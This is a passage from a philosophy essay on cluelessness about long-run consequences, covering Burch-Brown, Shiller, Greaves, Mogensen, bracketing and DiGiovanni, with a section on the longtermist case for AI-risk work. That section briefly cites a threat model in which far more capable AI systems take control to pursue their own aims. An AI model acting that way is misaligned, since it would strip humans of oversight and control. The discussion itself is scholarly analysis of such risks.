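Friederich suggests a partial answer. Researchers can study the systematic effects that a type of act has across many circumstances. They cannot trace effects that depend on countless coincidences, but symmetry is most plausible for those effects. A consequentialist could therefore investigate the systematic effects and set the others aside. I don't expect this to cover everything, because a systematic effect that takes two centuries to appear may have left no evidence yet, and researchers can't test for an effect that nobody has thought of.

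Every act also belongs to many types. When Richard spares Angie, he spares a life, acts on a whim, leaves a witness to a massacre and, in Lenman's story, saves an ancestor of Hitler. These types may have very different average consequences. Burch-Brown can rule out the last description as a strategy, since Richard can't know who anyone's descendants will be, but Richard could still use many other descriptions.

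The choice is easier if we compare strategies instead of asking which type the act really belongs to. Suppose helping a stranger has an average advantage of 2 units in nine cases out of ten and −8 units in the tenth, when the stranger is drunk and wants help starting a car. Always helping has an average advantage of 1 unit. Someone who can recognise the bad cases and refuses to help in them averages 1.8. Narrower strategies are not always better, because there are fewer past cases to learn from and people may misapply complicated rules. But we can weigh these drawbacks without finding a uniquely correct description of the act.

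### Shiller's rival reply

Shiller would avoid much of this difficulty by denying that ordinary acts have such large hidden effects. He argues that if objective chance leaves enough futures open after each act, the effects of ordinary acts soon dissipate, in the sense that these acts hardly change the probability of anything we care about in the far future, such as a genocide.

He illustrates this with two coins, one biased to land heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. We start with one coin and switch to the other whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The tenth toss has about an 83% chance of matching the first coin's bias, so the initial choice still matters a great deal. By the hundredth toss, the chance is a little under 51%. The initial choice has almost no influence on the distant result, even though every toss strongly influences the next.

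Shiller also needs there to be far more possible futures than levels of value a future could have. To estimate the number of levels, he rates each second of an eighty-year life on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000. This gives about 10<sup>13</sup> possible totals for one life and 10<sup>31</sup> for a population of a quintillion. A deck of cards has about 10<sup>67</sup> orderings. If each ordering were equally likely and led to a different future, there would be about 10<sup>36</sup> futures for every level of value.

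One objection is that a tiny change in probability can still matter if the future is large enough. Friederich reports that Greaves and William MacAskill consider 10<sup>24</sup> future people a conservative estimate of humanity's potential. But the typical error in a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size. For a sample of 10<sup>67</sup> futures, it would be around 10<sup>−33</sup> or less. Multiplied by 10<sup>24</sup> lives, that is at most about a billionth of a life. If the sampling assumption holds, Shiller has rescued something very like Moore's idea that the effects of an act diminish over time.

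The sampling assumption is also the argument's weakest point. The futures an act leaves open need to resemble independent draws, so that a bias in some of them is not evidence of a bias in the rest. An act that pushed many of them in the same direction would violate this assumption, just as correlated noise undermines Burch-Brown's argument. Shiller accepts that some special acts have lasting effects of this kind, but thinks routine acts do not, partly because we seldom find such effects in hindsight. But hindsight is a weak test, because we see only one history and could not tell from it whether an act had raised the chance of a later genocide from 10% to 10.1%.

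Shiller's reply also requires genuine chance, which Burch-Brown's argument does not. But if Shiller is right about chance and sampling, someone who faces a routine choice only once can ignore its remote effects without relying on thousands of similar acts to average them out.

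## Does the argument help with complex cluelessness and the case for prioritizing AI risk?

Greaves thinks that simple cases, such as helping an old lady across the road, are fairly harmless. She is much more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, which arises when three conditions hold for a pair of acts:

1. We have some reason to expect the first act's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better, because of a systematic tendency and not by accident.
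2. We have some reason to expect the same of the second act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it very highly, mainly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But a child who survives also adds to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Even if we knew the net effect on population, we would still have to decide whether the world has too many people or too few. She also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may stop demanding more.

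The principle of indifference does not help here. The arguments that the world is overpopulated are not symmetric with the arguments that it is underpopulated, and no plausible principle requires equal credences whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

### When the sign of the average is in dispute

Greaves mentions Burch-Brown only in a footnote, among writers who seem to treat cluelessness as a problem peculiar to consequentialism. *Clues for Consequentialists* came out two years before Greaves drew her distinction, so any comparison between them is an interpretation, but the main difference is fairly clear. Burch-Brown starts from a pattern of action that is better on average and shows how repetition makes the advantage reliable, whereas in a complex case we don't know whether the pattern is better on average.

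Suppose that in the earlier numerical example we know only that *d* is either +1 or −1. A policy of 40,000 acts has a 97.7% chance of doing better than the alternative if *d* is +1, and a 2.3% chance if it is −1. Repetition moves the probability further from 50% in either case, but it gives us no evidence about whether *d* is positive or negative.

If we could see the results of many acts, we could tell whether the expected advantage per act was +1 or −1. A total advantage of 40,000 units from 40,000 acts would favour +1 over −1 by about 3,000 to 1. Anyone whose initial probability for +1 was between 0.3 and 0.7 would then be more than 99.9% confident in it. But we can't observe the total, because it includes effects that continue to the end of history.

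Greaves explores the suggestion that no single probability for +1 is appropriate in the meantime, and that we should have imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions. If the probability of +1 is *p*, the expected value of each act is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If *p* ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the set, the expected value ranges from −0.4 to +0.4.

| Number of acts | Chance of doing better if *d* = +1 | Chance if *d* = −1 | Range if *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
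|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 49.8% to 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 48.4% to 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 36.3% to 63.7% |
| 40,000 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 30.9% to 69.1% |

For someone with these credences, repetition makes things worse in one respect. Every function in the set gives a single act a chance of close to 50% of doing better, but the chances they give for 40,000 acts vary widely.

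It is unclear what such a person should do. On a liberal rule, both acts are permissible, because neither has a higher expected value on every function. Greaves objects that this makes the situation too much like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good bales of hay. The donkey should have just picked one, but donors who face complex cluelessness feel a deeper discomfort. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which acts are permissible. She concedes, though, that the sceptic may be right that a rational agent should just settle on precise credences and maximize expected value.

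### How far does the problem spread?

Mogensen (2019) argues for a stronger conclusion in *Maximal cluelessness*, that an impartially benevolent donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The first saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the second spends about $7,500 on each experience it arranges for a critically ill child.

Mogensen's argument uses the maximality rule, on which an act is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every reasonable probability function. Nearly all the difference in expected value between the charities comes from their possible long-run effects, including tiny changes in the risk of human extinction. Mogensen thinks our evidence about these effects is so poor that Make-A-Wish will have the higher expected value on at least one reasonable function. If so, the donor may give to either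 charity.

The maximality rule has a well-known problem, which Mogensen takes from Adam Elga. Suppose the probability of rain could be anything from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule lets someone decline each in turn. Mogensen replies that the rival rules have problems of their own, and claims only that we can't rule this one out. He also admits he can't prove that our credences should be so spread out, and is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. But he lacks a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating our uncertainty.

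Greaves notes that her three conditions for complex cluelessness also fit everyday choices, such as which job to take or whether to give up caffeine, and few of us feel clueless about those. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim objects to her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. If Yim is right, Greaves has not answered the cluelessness objection even in the simple cases. Burch-Brown does not need a sharp distinction, but without one there may be fewer practices whose hidden effects we can trust not to outweigh their visible benefits.

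### The longtermist case for work on AI risk

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in many present decisions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend an especially demanding version in *The case for strong longtermism*, and work on the risks of artificial intelligence is one of their main examples. They describe how AI systems far more capable than humans might take control to pursue their own aims, or how an authoritarian government might use such systems to entrench its rule. Either outcome could last as long as civilization does, so the effects of preventing it would not fade.

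They start by assuming at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and cite expert estimates of 1% to 10%. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points (one chance in 100,000). They then multiply this reduction by the expected number of future people, 10<sup>24</sup>, and divide by the number of $100 donations in $1 billion. Each donation saves a trillion lives in expectation, or 100 lives on a far more cautious estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people. Bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100.

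Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports the estimates for AI. They also say that their argument depends crucially on the problem being neglected, so to the extent that funding has grown since 2021, another $1 billion may achieve less.

For complex cluelessness, however, the sign of the effect matters more than its size. Suppose that $1 billion has a probability *q* of reducing the risk by 0.001 percentage points and otherwise increases it by the same amount. On the cautious estimate of future people, $100 then saves an expected 100(2*q* − 1) lives, which beats bednets if *q* is above 50.0125%. A precise credence can easily meet that standard. But if *q* ranges from 0.49 to 0.6, the expected effect of $100 ranges from two lives lost to twenty lives saved, and assuming a larger future population only widens that range in both directions.

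Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI-safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Unlike helping an old lady, AI-safety work aims directly at the long-term outcome in question. They also don't think any reasonable set of probability functions contains one on which the work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

Mogensen is more doubtful. He says we have no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and can't expect any soon, because the effects unfold too slowly for us to observe. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues call Greaves and MacAskill's confidence unjustified. Following Friederich, they point out that attempts to reduce catastrophic risks can backfire. For example, smaller nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build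 a bioweapon.

Greaves and MacAskill's two dangers suggest how this could happen with AI. Research that makes AI systems do what their operators intend should reduce the risk that the systems take control, but it could also give an authoritarian leader a more dependable army and police force. Perhaps the first effect is much larger, but someone has to argue for that, because multiplying by the size of the future does not show which effect is larger.

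### Can repetition help here?

The statistical argument works best when people repeat an act many times, when its effects are fairly independent, and when we have evidence of its average result. Work on AI risk does poorly on all three counts.

Researchers can run thousands of experiments, and donors can make thousands of grants, but they are all trying to influence the same transition to advanced AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If humanity faced an endless series of separate AI transitions, repeating that spending each time would almost certainly prevent a catastrophe eventually. With only one transition, the benefits cannot average out over many trials. If the total risk is 0.1%, even a programme that eliminated it would have only a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

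The effects are also not independent. If safety research tends to bring forward the release of dangerous systems, a thousand grants for safety research share that tendency, which limits how much repetition can help. Funding several kinds of work, as Burch-Brown's remarks about climate policy might suggest, would help only if they did not all have the same flaw.

An experiment can show whether a training method makes a system follow instructions more reliably. But the longtermist argument depends on whether publishing such methods makes the next thousand years go better on average, which an experiment can't show.

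The natural reply is that we can justify an action by its expected value without having repeated it many times, as long as we have good reason to think that value is positive. Asteroid detection, another of Greaves and MacAskill's examples, supports this. Nobody has a long record of saving humanity from ten-kilometre asteroids, but we understand orbits well enough to be confident that finding such an asteroid early would improve our chances of survival. If survival is good, detection has positive expected value. It is harder to tell whether a grant for AI research does, because we understand much less about how it affects what companies and governments do, not because we lack repeated cases.

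Greaves and MacAskill add that if no direct intervention looked good enough, society could fund research to find a better one, or save its money until one appeared. That lowers the standard their argument has to meet. But the same doubts arise about whether future people would use the knowledge or money well.

### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose that we set aside, or "bracket", the consequences about which we are clueless and decide based on the rest. They illustrate this with Mogensen's two charities. Suppose a donation to the malaria charity is worth 10 units to one child, and a donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations get −100 if humanity depletes its resources and +50 if it does not. The probability of depletion is 0.3 if we give to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if we give to the malaria charity.

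Giving to Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 6, while giving to the malaria charity has an expected value ranging from −60 to 15. Neither is better on every probability function. If we bracket future generations, the comparison is 10 against 1.

There are two ways to bracket. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each beneficiary separately and ignore those for whom we can't say which option is better. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which we can say which option is better. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, because the bottom-up approach can lead us to choose an option that is worse overall however things turn out.

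For example, suppose that choosing option A over option B makes Ann lose 1 unit, while the effects on Bob and Cat depend on a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, Bob gains 10 and Cat loses 5. If it lands tails, Bob loses 5 and Cat gains 10. A is better than B by 4 units in total either way. But if the probability of heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, we are clueless about whether A is better for Bob and about whether it is better for Cat, so bottom-up bracketing counts only the effect on Ann and recommends B.

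Both versions can also rank options in a circle, which seems to expose an agent to a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave everyone worse off. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the agent choose among whole plans, but they suspect this mishandles some decisions about gathering information.

If bracketing works, it favours bednets over AI-risk work, since we usually know more about effects on people alive now. It would also let Burch-Brown recommend a policy of everyday kindness even when people dispute whether its hidden effects are good or bad overall. But she would have to give up the important assurance that the world will go better if people follow the policy often enough, because the policy is better only after we set aside most of its consequences.

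It may not be possible to set the far future aside neatly. Distributing bednets changes who is born, and it is unclear who counts as the same beneficiary when different acts create different people. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting regions of space and time instead of people.

### Unawareness and its critics

DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, gives a more general argument in a June 2026 post. He starts from the premise that we are justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if we have some reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give the first a higher expected value. We have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, and DiGiovanni thinks it always is, partly because nobody has thought of some important possibilities. He concludes that we are never justified in preferring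 any act on impartial grounds, although honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us.

DiGiovanni would trust an intuitive judgment if we deeply understood the mechanisms and had a record of success in similar cases. Burch-Brown's examples of dice and climate largely meet this standard, but judgments about the total consequences of our acts do not.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that unawareness requires no major change to decision theory, because we can add a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and estimate its probability and value as best we can. DiGiovanni objects that any precise estimate would be arbitrary. Gregory Lewis, whom he quotes, instead points to the record of forecasters, whose guesses about hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. This is some evidence that our judgment is useful, but forecasters learn from questions that resolve within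 a few years, and nobody has had such feedback on predictions about the far future.

Chappell (2023, *The cluelessness objection*) considers whether near-term expected value can still guide utilitarians when the long-term stakes are far larger. Chappell earlier demanded that the sceptic give a reason to revise the value of a saved life. This demand is less effective in complex cases, where the sceptic does give reasons, even if they point both ways. Chappell also argues that some acts are so obviously better than others that we should reject any philosophical argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni answers that we can't simply perceive which act has better total consequences, because we have to weigh them up.

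Chappell's argument is persuasive when the alternative is that we have no impartial reason to prefer saving lives to letting people die. It gives less support to AI-risk work, because it is not as obvious that a particular research grant or policy campaign does more good than harm.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. That is not strong evidence against the essays, since all three had defended versions of the view under attack.

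One of the two second prizes went to a defence of bottom-up bracketing by an author writing as Impartial Partially. The author argues that our reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. DiGiovanni found this fairly convincing but doubted that we could use it to decide what to do, since bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

Magnus Vinding won the other second prize for an attack on the maximality rule. Under that rule, a single probability function that ranks two acts differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the whole range favours an act. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If the probability that *d* = +1 runs from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected value of acting runs from −0.4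 to 0.8, and the score against doing nothing is 0.2/0.6, or one third. But if the upper limit is 0.6, the score is minus one third. As Clifton objects, the boundaries of our credences are too fuzzy to support this kind of calculation.

The winner, Elliott Thornley, argues that even very imprecise credences can justify some preferences. Suppose policy A is worth either +1 or −1, policy B is worth the opposite, and policy C is worth −0.1 whatever happens. If the probability that A is worth +1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, neither A nor B has a higher expected value than C at every probability in that range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of zero at every probability, which is better than −0.1. So an impartial agent has a reason to prefer the coin toss to C, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion.

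Thornley also suggests choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one function in the set. Clifton thinks this is very weak support for an act. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, where the best choice would be to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.
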